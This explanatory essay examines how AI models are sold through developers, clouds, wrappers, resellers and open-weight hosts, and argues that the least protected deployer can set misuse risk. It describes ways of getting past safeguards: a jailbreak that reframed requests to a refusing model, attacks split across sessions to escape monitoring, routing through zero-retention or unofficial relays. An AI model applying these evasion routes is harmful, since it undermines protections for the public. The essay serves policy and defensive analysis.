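# Ecosystem safety set by the least protected deployer of a model

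## Models, deployers and the layers of protection

Companies that train large AI models sell access to them in several ways at once. Anthropic offers its Claude models in its own apps, through a programming interface for other businesses, and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other companies build products on those models or resell access to them. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Each route has its own protections against misuse, including filters, rules about who may sign up, and records of who asked for what. Ecosystem safety is the protection that all these routes provide together. If nine companies guard a model well and a tenth guards it badly, an attacker willing to try several companies may still be able to misuse the model through the tenth.

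The organisation that trains a model is its developer. A deployer is any organisation that makes a model available to users, whether or not it trained it. Anthropic is both, because it trains Claude and offers it in its own chat app, while Amazon is only a deployer when it offers Claude to its cloud customers. A safeguard is any measure for stopping misuse, from training a model to refuse certain requests to closing an account. Deployers matter because users rarely run large models themselves. Few organisations have the hardware, data and engineers to do so, according to *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 security studies (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

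### The path of one request

Suppose a student asks a homework app how vaccines work. The app is a wrapper, a product built on another company's model, which it reaches through a programming interface (an API). The app's maker rents the model from a cloud platform. Its software assembles the text the model will receive from standing instructions, the student's question and perhaps a page from a textbook. The maker sees all of this and also holds the student's login and email address. It can block the question or close the student's account. No company that handles the question after the maker knows as much about the student.

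The request then goes out under the maker's own account, so the companies upstream see one customer where there may be a hundred thousand students. To tell users apart, OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that the maker attach a safety identifier to every request. This is a stable code for each end user, such as a scrambled email address. If a wrapper's traffic repeatedly scores as high-risk, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, and carry no identifiers, it cuts the whole organisation off from the model. With identifiers, it can cut off only the user responsible, but it still asks the maker to stop that person from opening a new account, because OpenAI would see the new account only as a new code. OpenAI's identity check also verifies the organisation and not the individual user, an analyst told IT Brew (2025).

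Some wrappers send their requests through a gateway, a service that forwards each request to whichever provider can serve it. The gateway's operator can read the traffic too. The gateway described in Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* passes along the code that identifies the user, if the wrapper has set one, and keeps it attached when a request falls back from one provider to another.

Who can see a request on a cloud platform depends on the platform, the model and sometimes the contract. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, runs automated checks over it, and may have its own staff read what the checks flag. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic flagged by a safety classifier, a separate model that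 screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It doesn't keep even flagged traffic for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. AWS's *Data retention* says that it keeps no traffic to Claude Opus 4.8. AWS does not share the records with the model's developer, and it can suspend a customer from one model or from all of Bedrock.

Microsoft screens prompts and answers in real time for the OpenAI models it hosts, and reviews a sample of a customer's traffic when its systems detect signs of abuse. OpenAI receives none of this data. Customers with Microsoft's approval can turn off the storage and human review, though automated checks may continue and Microsoft can still restrict their access. When customers use Claude on the same platform, Anthropic processes the data. According to Google Cloud's documentation on abuse monitoring, Google logs prompts to ordinary models only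 after a classifier flags suspected abuse, and by default exempts customers with a master agreement. It logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days for models it classes as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, unless the developer has approved an exemption.

These rules change quickly. In June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 only if they agreed to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for 30 days of storage and human review. AWS now labels that setting "legacy" and shares nothing. Google Cloud still tells customers they must enable sharing of Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the retained data is kept inside Google's own environment. The Google passage names only Anthropic's June models, so it is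 probably out of date, but the conflict could leave customers unsure who reads the logs.

The request then reaches the model, which may answer or decline. The answer returns by the same route, and each company along it gets another chance to stop it. OpenAI sometimes holds an answer back while it runs extra checks, and no text appears if the answer fails them. The app's maker can also filter the answer before the student reads it. The model's developer may see none of this. For example, if the student's question went to Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, Anthropic never receives the text.

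### Kinds of deployer

In a developer's own service, such as ChatGPT or the Claude app, one company trains the model, runs it and holds the user's account. A cloud platform splits those roles between companies. Under Microsoft's terms for models it hosts for other developers, Microsoft runs the servers and processes the prompts, while the developer stays accountable for the model and its outputs. A wrapper adds another company, which controls the user's account but usually not the model or the servers it runs on.

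A reseller relay passes many customers' requests to a model through its own accounts, often against the developer's terms. The company upstream sees only the relay's accounts, which mix traffic from unrelated customers. Zhou and colleagues point out that customers who buy through an intermediary cannot verify which model is answering without additional mechanisms.

Fine-tuning alters a finished model by training it further on new examples, say to make it write in a hospital's house style. If a customer does this through a provider's interface, the new version stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can inspect it. Microsoft tests such versions for harmful answers and records whether each one is fit to deploy. No provider is involved when someone fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model. Many companies host open-weight models, altered or not, for paying customers, and anyone with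 enough hardware can run one without a host.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Most measures against misuse fall into four layers, and Anthropic lists the same four for Fable 5's protection against hacking. The first is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Safety classifiers, the second layer, screen the model's inputs and outputs. Identity checks limit who gets access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a vetted programme for security professionals that ties approval to a particular person or organisation, project and model, so knowing the model's name is not enough to get access. The fourth layer is monitoring after the fact, which searches stored records for patterns that no single request would reveal.

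Developers stack the layers because each one sometimes fails. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. Tighter settings miss fewer dangerous requests but block more innocent ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5's hacking classifiers a wide "safety margin", so they block many innocent requests.

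Whether a layer of protection holds up under a weak deployer depends on where the layer sits. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes controls built into the software from controls on how people access it. A developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, which changes the model itself, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who wants diagnoses, which leaves the model's capabilities unchanged. Of the four layers, refusal training is in the model, while classifiers, identity checks and monitoring are part of the service around it.

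Anthropic sells a single model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos is available only to approved partners. Anthropic can also adjust a service after release. When Fable 5 kept handing harmless biology questions to a less capable model, the company changed the safeguards and cut those handovers by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A developer cannot change the safeguards this way on a model file that others have already downloaded. Shevlane observes that developers cannot revoke information they have handed over, and that recipients can pass it on.

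Refusal training travels with a model's weights, but whoever holds the weights can train it away and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on models in use, finds that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls on the platform can persist. Those platform controls stay on the original provider's servers, however, so they don't protect a copy run elsewhere. Researchers are working on protections that would survive inside a published model, for instance by erasing dangerous knowledge from it, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes these as early-stage and technically demanding.

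The table applies this to each kind of deployer. "Upstream" means the cloud platform or developer that actually runs the model.

| Deployer | Refusal training | Safety classifiers | Identity checks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Intact | Developer's | Developer checks the user | Developer |
| Cloud platform | Intact | Cloud's, developer's or both | Cloud checks the business customer | Usually the cloud, sometimes the developer |
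| Wrapper | Intact | Upstream's, plus any the wrapper adds | Wrapper checks the user; upstream checks the wrapper | Both, but upstream may not be able to tell users apart |
| Reseller relay | Intact, if the relay serves the model it advertises | Upstream's | Relay's, if it has any | Upstream sees pooled traffic |
| Fine-tuned version | Possibly weakened or gone | Depends on the host | Depends on the host | Depends on the host |
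| Host of an open-weight model | Intact, unless someone has altered the weights | Host's, if it has any | Host's, if it has any | Host's, if it has any |

How much protection real deployers add in practice varies a good deal, even for the same model.

### Jailbreaks, uplift and zero data retention

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, if a newspaper has an AI crossword helper that gives hints but refuses to give answers, a jailbreak might be an odd preamble that makes it print the solution to 7 across. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers across many different requests, even in unrelated domains. The preamble would be universal if it worked on every clue, and on the sudoku and the chess problem as well, rather than only on 7 across.

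Uplift is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the other tools available. A jailbreak gives no uplift if the attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, however clever the jailbreak is. Anthropic includes uplift in a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, using the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, would count as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

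Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and is much less worried about flaws those models can find. The capabilities one deployer leaves unblocked therefore already affect which ones another thinks are worth blocking.

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have good reasons to want this. But suppose a reader asks the crossword helper for the first letter of 7 across, then in a new session for the second, and so on. Each request looks like a request for a hint, and only someone with the whole series can see that the reader has extracted the answer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, and that some serious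 risks become visible only across several. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic's real-time classifiers still run, and Anthropic keeps their results and may store flagged conversations for up to two years. It requires 30 days of retention by default on every platform for its most capable models, which are listed in *Covered Models*, with temporary exceptions for eligible customers. Anthropic and OpenAI are also building a compromise in which the records can stay in storage that the customer controls while automated systems search them for patterns. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, while in Anthropic's, the alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate them.

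### Three routes through the weakest deployer

Because protection is so uneven, the least protected deployer of a model can sometimes set the risk for everyone. In *substitution*, an attacker blocked at one deployer switches to a less protected one. In *transfer*, a jailbreak found on one model or deployment also works on another, which may be much better protected. In *combination*, an attacker divides a task among several models so that none receives the whole task.

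## When the least protected deployer sets the risk

It is easy to overstate what one careless company can do to everyone else's safety. Set out as an argument, the claim has three premises:

1. Deployers protect the same model, or models of similar ability, unequally.
2. Attackers can find a weakly protected deployer and get access to it.
3. Either the weak deployer's model is capable enough for what the attacker wants to do, or what the attacker learns there also works on a better protected deployer.

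If all of this holds and the weak deployer's model is capable enough, the other deployers cannot reduce the risk below the level the weak one leaves, however much they spend on safeguards. If the attacker instead uses the weak deployer for practice, the strong deployer's safeguards protect less than tests of that deployer alone would suggest. If the attacker combines models, the weak one needs to be capable enough only for the part of the task that the stronger deployers refuse.

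The conclusion applies to a particular attacker with a particular task. A lightly guarded small model might set the risk for scam emails, which it writes well, but make no difference to the risk that someone finds a new flaw in an operating system, which it can't help with. Strong safeguards are still useful, because a refusal stops someone who tries one chatbot and gives up. The premises can also fail. For example, if a deployer with no filters accepts only traceable payments, a cautious attacker may consider the risk of being identified worse than the effort of getting around filters elsewhere.

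### Weakest links, best shots and total effort

Economists have a simple model of this kind of problem. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian imagines a city that needs a wall. In the case he calls total effort, the city's safety depends on the builders' combined work. In the weakest link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point, because that is where the enemy will climb over. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters. Varian cites a 1983 analysis by the economist Jack Hirshleifer of how these cases change what people contribute.

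Each of two builders chooses an effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit and gains *v*ᵢ if the city survives. The city survives with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ in the total-effort case, min(*x*₁, *x*₂) in the weakest-link case and max(*x*₁, *x*₂) in the best-shot case. Each builder picks the effort that maximizes *P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

Under total effort or best shot, the builder with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the building and the other free-rides. With a weakest link, the builder with the least to gain per unit of cost decides how safe the city is. The other has no reason to build higher, because a tall section of wall next to a low one protects nobody. If builders' costs vary, adding more builders helps under total effort, since a newcomer may be able to build cheaply, but hurts with a weakest link, since a newcomer may find building expensive.

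Substitution is a weakest-link problem whenever several deployers offer models that are good enough for the attacker's task, because the attacker can choose the least protected one. Each new host or relay is another possible weak point. Repairing widely used software is closer to a best-shot problem, because one company with a powerful model can find a flaw and everyone who installs the fix benefits. Detecting an attacker who spreads work over many providers is closer to a total-effort problem, because each provider's records add evidence.

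Varian's careless builder lives in the city and shares the harm, but a careless deployer often bears little of the harm it causes. Suppose a company that hosts a model could prevent $10 million of expected damage to hospitals by spending $1 million on safeguards. If only $200,000 of that damage would come back to the company, through lawsuits or lost customers, it is $800,000 better off doing nothing, and others bear the remaining $9.8 million. Grossklags (2008) applied the same three cases to computer security to investigate why most people who say they care about security don't protect their machines well, even though the tools are readily available.

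The weakest-link model also implies that careful deployers should relax to the level of careless ones, but not all of them do. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's hacking safeguards in the month before launch (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). But Anthropic believed the underlying model was better at hacking than any other, so attackers could not get the same abilities from a careless competitor. In that situation, a company's own safeguards matter a great deal.

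### How an attacker might choose

A made-up example shows how substitution and transfer differ. An attacker can use a strong service, which has a better model and good safeguards, or a weak service, which has a worse model and almost no safeguards. The attacker picks the service with the highest capability minus difficulty, where difficulty includes the time, money and risk of getting caught involved in getting past the safeguards.

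| Situation | Strong service | Weak service | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 − 80 = 20 | 70 − 5 = 65 | Weak service, capability 70 |
| Strong service adds safeguards | 100 − 95 = 5 | 70 − 5 = 65 | Weak service, capability 70 |
| Only the weak service adds safeguards | 100 − 80 = 20 | 70 − 55 = 15 | Strong service, capability 100 |
| Attacker practises on the weak service | 100 − 30 = 70 | 70 − 5 = 65 | Strong service, capability 100 |

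At the start, the attacker chooses the weak service. Hardening the strong service doesn't change this choice, even if the cost there rises to 500. Raising the weak service's cost above 50 does, because the attacker is then left with less than 20 from using it.

Protecting the weak service sends the attacker to a better model, but the attacker now pays 80 for a net gain of 20, instead of 5 for a net gain of 65. An attacker who can spend only 40 can no longer use either service. The strong service's safeguards also begin to affect the attacker's net gain again. An attacker with unlimited funds would be deterred only if using the strong service cost more than 100 and using the weak one cost more than 70.

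In the last row, the weak service's cost is back at 5, but the attacker uses it to learn how to get past the strong service at lower cost. The total cost of the strong service, including the practice, falls to 30, and the attacker gets the full 100. A test that put this cost at 80 would have been right only for attackers who start from scratch. More hardening does help here, because if the strong service raised the total cost above 35, the attacker would go back to the weak service and get 70 instead of 100.

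Real services can differ this much. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes automated tests by Anthropic in which simulated attackers had 400 turns and could rewind whenever a safeguard blocked them. They succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. An attacker would have done much better with Opus 4.8 on these tasks, most of which were simple. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

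### Amazon's report and the Fable 5 shutdown

Four days after Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could use it because of a jailbreak. The argument that followed was largely about whether other models could do the same thing.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, like the later 5.1 pair, were one underlying model. Only selected partners had Mythos 5, the less restricted version. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

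Amazon is both a deployer of Claude and one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that the company promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials that was scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies' models.

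The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon researchers' paper. She writes that they gave the models code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers got results by framing the request differently. They then turned those results by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing repairs. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns,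 these centred on Fable 5's ability to write "proofs of concept", small programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real. Security teams use these programs to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can use them too.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had demonstrated how to exploit only one of these flaws, and Anthropic said that all eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outside experts reached a similar view. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes an open letter from security leaders that also named GPT-5.5, Kimi and two of Anthropic's other models as able to replicate the capability.

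An attacker could have used GPT-5.5 or Kimi instead of Fable 5 to do what Amazon's researchers did, so switching Fable 5 off made those tasks no harder for anyone with access to either of the other models. This supports the claim about substitution, though the evidence covers only what the models could do and includes no attacker who moved from one to another.

Officials saw a different danger. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports one official as saying that other models on the market did not pose the same national security risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. According to the administration's account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the stronger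 model, Mythos 5. If that account was right, Fable 5 was the least protected way to reach those abilities, GPT-5.5 and Kimi were no substitute, and switching Fable 5 off removed a real danger.

Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The available evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, but it is less informative about what someone else could have got with the same technique. If the flaws in a test are easy enough for Haiku to exploit, the test can't show how a jailbroken Fable 5 would do on hard ones. A better test would apply the technique to flaws that weaker models miss and compare Fable 5's results with those of Mythos 5.

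The government may also have had reasons unrelated to how the models compared. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to Nolan, Anthropic told the same outlet that the White House had not raised this with the company. Officials also said Anthropic had brushed off their concerns, while a source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce under secretary, told a congressional committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call.

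R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, yet the government did not put similar controls on it. The objection is fair if the technique was the problem, but leaving GPT-5.5 alone was consistent if the problem was access to Mythos-level abilities. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that later in June OpenAI delayed the full launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company to face limits on a new release.

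The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during coding and debugging. This weakened the model for defenders to some extent, as Moussouris had warned any attempt to fix the behaviour would.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws. For those flaws, the new classifier may mostly change which model answers, much like hardening the strong service in the made-up example. The classifier would be more useful if the technique also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

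### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier. The two sets overlap a good deal:

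| Anthropic's axis | What it covers | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much uplift the jailbreak gives | Unlocks |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | None |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the technique | Diffusion |
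| None | Whether it works for a single message, a conversation or a long autonomous task | Depth |

On Anthropic's scale, a scorer rates the jailbreak on each axis and adds up the results. A technique that works on only one flaw gets zero for breadth. A technique that is already public gets full marks for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential gets zero. The total sets a minimum level, which the scorer can raise if, for instance, no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with another. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

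Capability gain matters more than the other axes. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. The Log4Shell jailbreak therefore drops from serious to zero once other tools offer the same capability, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would also score at or near zero. Officials who thought it gave access to Mythos's full abilities would have given it a high score for capability gain. The scale would have narrowed their disagreement with Anthropic to something further testing could check, though it would not have settled the disagreement.

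CNAS's "unlocks" axis puts content that isn't very dangerous at the same low end as dangerous content that is already available, whereas Anthropic's capability gain mainly measures what is new. CNAS's universality axis also extends beyond hacking, the only field Anthropic's scale covers. Measuring depth is useful because an attack may take hours of continuous work, and a jailbreak that produces one forbidden reply may fail long before the attack is finished.

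CNAS also wants the government to run the process. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the ecosystem. This would show whether the jailbreak transfers from one model to another. If the agencies also compared what each model could do once jailbroken, they would learn whether an attacker could use a weaker model instead.

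Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. One of its criticisms is that the companies whose models are scored would own the scale. This is a practical worry because, as Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, AI companies already contest the severity of outsiders' findings and decide alone how quickly to respond.

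Resilient Cyber also criticizes the scale for leaving out where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than the same jailbreak of a model that can act on a company's live systems. CVSS base scores also leave this out, and the US government has stopped using them to set its repair deadlines. When many deployers offer one model, a single score for a jailbreak of that model can't be right for all of them.

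### When every deployer can point to another

The main objection to measuring uplift against other tools is that it gives every deployer an excuse. In June, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market. A competitor could say the same about its next model and point to Fable 5. If each new release has to be only about as risky as what is already available, the market as a whole can become more dangerous without any one company taking a step that looks unreasonable. A company can even use its own models as the comparison. Five of the eight models that matched Fable 5's demonstration were Anthropic's.

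A deployer's excuse that better safeguards on its part would achieve nothing can also be true. Suppose the made-up example had a second weak service, identical to the first. If either one raised its cost from 5 to 55, the attacker would use the other and lose nothing. But if both raised their costs to 55, the attacker's best net gain would fall from 65 to 20. The effect of one deployer acting alone is therefore a bad guide to what they should all do.

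One reply is that uplift is meant for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. A security team with fifty reports should start with the jailbreaks that give attackers something new. Blocking everything else has drawbacks, as programmers found with the new classifier. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more from knowing about flaws than attackers do, which is partly why it tolerates the discovery of flaws that other models can find.

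This is a convincing way to sort reports if the comparison accounts for how hard the alternatives are to use. A rival model that finds the same flaw only after a difficult jailbreak, or only for customers who have passed an identity check, is a poor substitute for one that finds it on request. Anthropic addressed this point in June, when it said that other public models needed no bypass to find the flaws in the demonstration it had seen.

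How much protection each deployer owes is a separate question, and liability law can give deployers a reason to provide it. Varian finds that strict liability, where a party pays for a failure however careful it was, doesn't work well in the weakest-link case, because the system needs care from everyone and those who expect full compensation have little reason to take it. He recommends a negligence rule instead, in which a court sets a standard of due care and, if the system fails, anyone who fell short of it pays for the others' losses. When everyone else meets the standard, each party does best by meeting it too. Under this rule, a deployer could not escape liability by showing that a competitor was just as careless.

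That result depends on everyone else complying. Varian notes that his model has many other stable outcomes, in which everyone takes less care, although a legal standard helps by giving them all the same level to aim for. To apply the rule to AI, courts would also have to work out which deployer an attacker had used and what that deployer had done to prevent misuse, and they would need some power over the deployer. Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Thomas and colleagues it was still unclear how the US government would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer guardrails. A due-care rule could bind Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would be much harder to apply to someone running a downloaded model anonymously from another country.

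## Clouds, wrappers and resellers of the same model

The argument about the least protected deployer assumes that services protect the same model unequally. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for public evidence of such differences. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts that run other companies' models: the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

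The study uses 29 questions to assess what a company discloses, such as whether a model's name always refers to the same version and whether the company's published safety tests identify the version it now sells. It uses four separate questions for hosts. One author scored the answers from public documents and ordinary API access, using archived web pages where a document had changed. The other checked whether the evidence supported each score. The nine developers averaged 44% of the available points. Most publish detailed safety tests, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests is the one that was tested.

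Abraham and Bucknall also found four ways in which services that offer the same model differ:

| Kind of difference | Example | Possible effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service filters GPT-5 traffic by default; OpenAI's own API has no such default filter | A request that fails at one service may succeed at the other |
| Lifecycle | Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026; Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September 10 | An old model, with old safeguards, stays on sale |
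| Deprecation | Cohere retired a version of its Command R model in September 2025; Bedrock served it until August 2026 and published no notice explaining the gap | The same, and customers may not know the developer has moved on |
| Quantization (storing a model's parameters less precisely to run it more cheaply) | Together AI states the precision at which it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b; Groq does not | The model may behave differently, perhaps including what it refuses |

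Only the filter is itself a safeguard. Claude 3 Haiku is a small model from 2024, so an attacker gained very little from its extra 143 days on Bedrock. OpenAI's API lacks Microsoft's filter but has other protections, including the checks that can hold back an answer or cut off a user. Abraham and Bucknall compared documents and did not send harmful requests to both services, so their study can't show which one an attacker would find easier to misuse. It does show that the safeguards around a model depend on where the customer buys it, and that the developer's own service doesn't always have the most filters.

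Outsiders could settle the matter by testing the services, but contracts discourage this. Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere bans it outright, while OpenAI, Anthropic and others forbid using their services to build competing products. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect people who test services in good faith.

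A test result may also go out of date quickly. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, note that one model name can lead to different configurations depending on the date, region or account type. Over two months, they collected 69,600 readings, across six model names, of a code that OpenAI attaches to its answers to indicate the configuration behind them. The code was not stable enough to identify a system for any of the six names, even for dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. An outsider can't tell whether a changed code reflects different safeguards or something unrelated, such as new hardware. Someone who finds the weakest host therefore can't assume it is still the weakest a month later.

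### What the developer loses sight of

Zero data retention hides patterns that are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success.

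A conspicuous attacker may still get caught, because OpenAI, for example, limits a zero-retention customer's access once enough requests look suspicious. But the provider can't later read an attempt that succeeded without being flagged, so it may never learn about the vulnerability.

An attacker whose requests all look innocent is harder to catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that none revealed the whole project. A procurement manager in Moscow asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. These requests looked mundane until an investigator put them together and saw an effort to evade European export controls. Investigators need stored conversations to find such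 patterns, and also to spot a stolen password or key, which usually shows up as a change in how a customer behaves.

Some people choose zero retention to hide their content. One platform for virologists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve did this, and it also rerouted the requests Claude refused. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners.

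Anthropic was nevertheless loosening its 30-day retention rule by early September 2026, after businesses objected (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). The temporary exception mainly covers customers' internal business applications, which limits the danger because a bank, for example, can identify its own employees. But Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude offer zero retention to their own business customers. In those cases, Anthropic may have neither the text nor a clear view of who wrote it.

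Even with full logs, a wrapper's pooled users are hard to tell apart, and the optional safety identifiers distinguish them only as well as the wrapper's sign-up process does. For products that people can try without logging in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID, so a blocked visitor might get a new identifier by starting a new session. A mistaken block can be permanent, because OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

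Identifiers don't help when the wrapper itself is the problem. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played most of the people customers could talk to, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Even perfect identifiers would have led Anthropic to the victims. The standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing inside a conversation showed that the customer was paying to talk to someone who didn't exist.

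### Services that sell one model and supply another

OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to customers in China, Russia and some other countries, and many researchers elsewhere find official access expensive. Unofficial sellers meet the demand. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a seller a "shadow API" if it offers indirect access to closed models, gets around the developer's regional blocks, sells access on its own credentials and doesn't publicly document where requests go. The definition excludes Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, which sends requests to many models and discloses its routes.

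Zhang and colleagues searched the code behind research papers and found 17 shadow APIs, used in 187 papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17. Four had shut down by the time the team finished writing.

The team closely tested eight models from each of three of the services, for a total of 24 listings. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to identify the model behind each listing. It sends a set of chosen questions, converts the answers into a point in a mathematical space, and finds the known model whose point is closest. Eleven of the 24 listings (46%) failed this check. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official service's.

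Some of the failures look like ordinary fraud. One service's GPT-4o-mini answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and two services sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but seemed to supply its non-reasoning one. Others are harder to explain as fraud, because the customer seemed to get a larger model than the one listed. One listing for GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and one for GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5.

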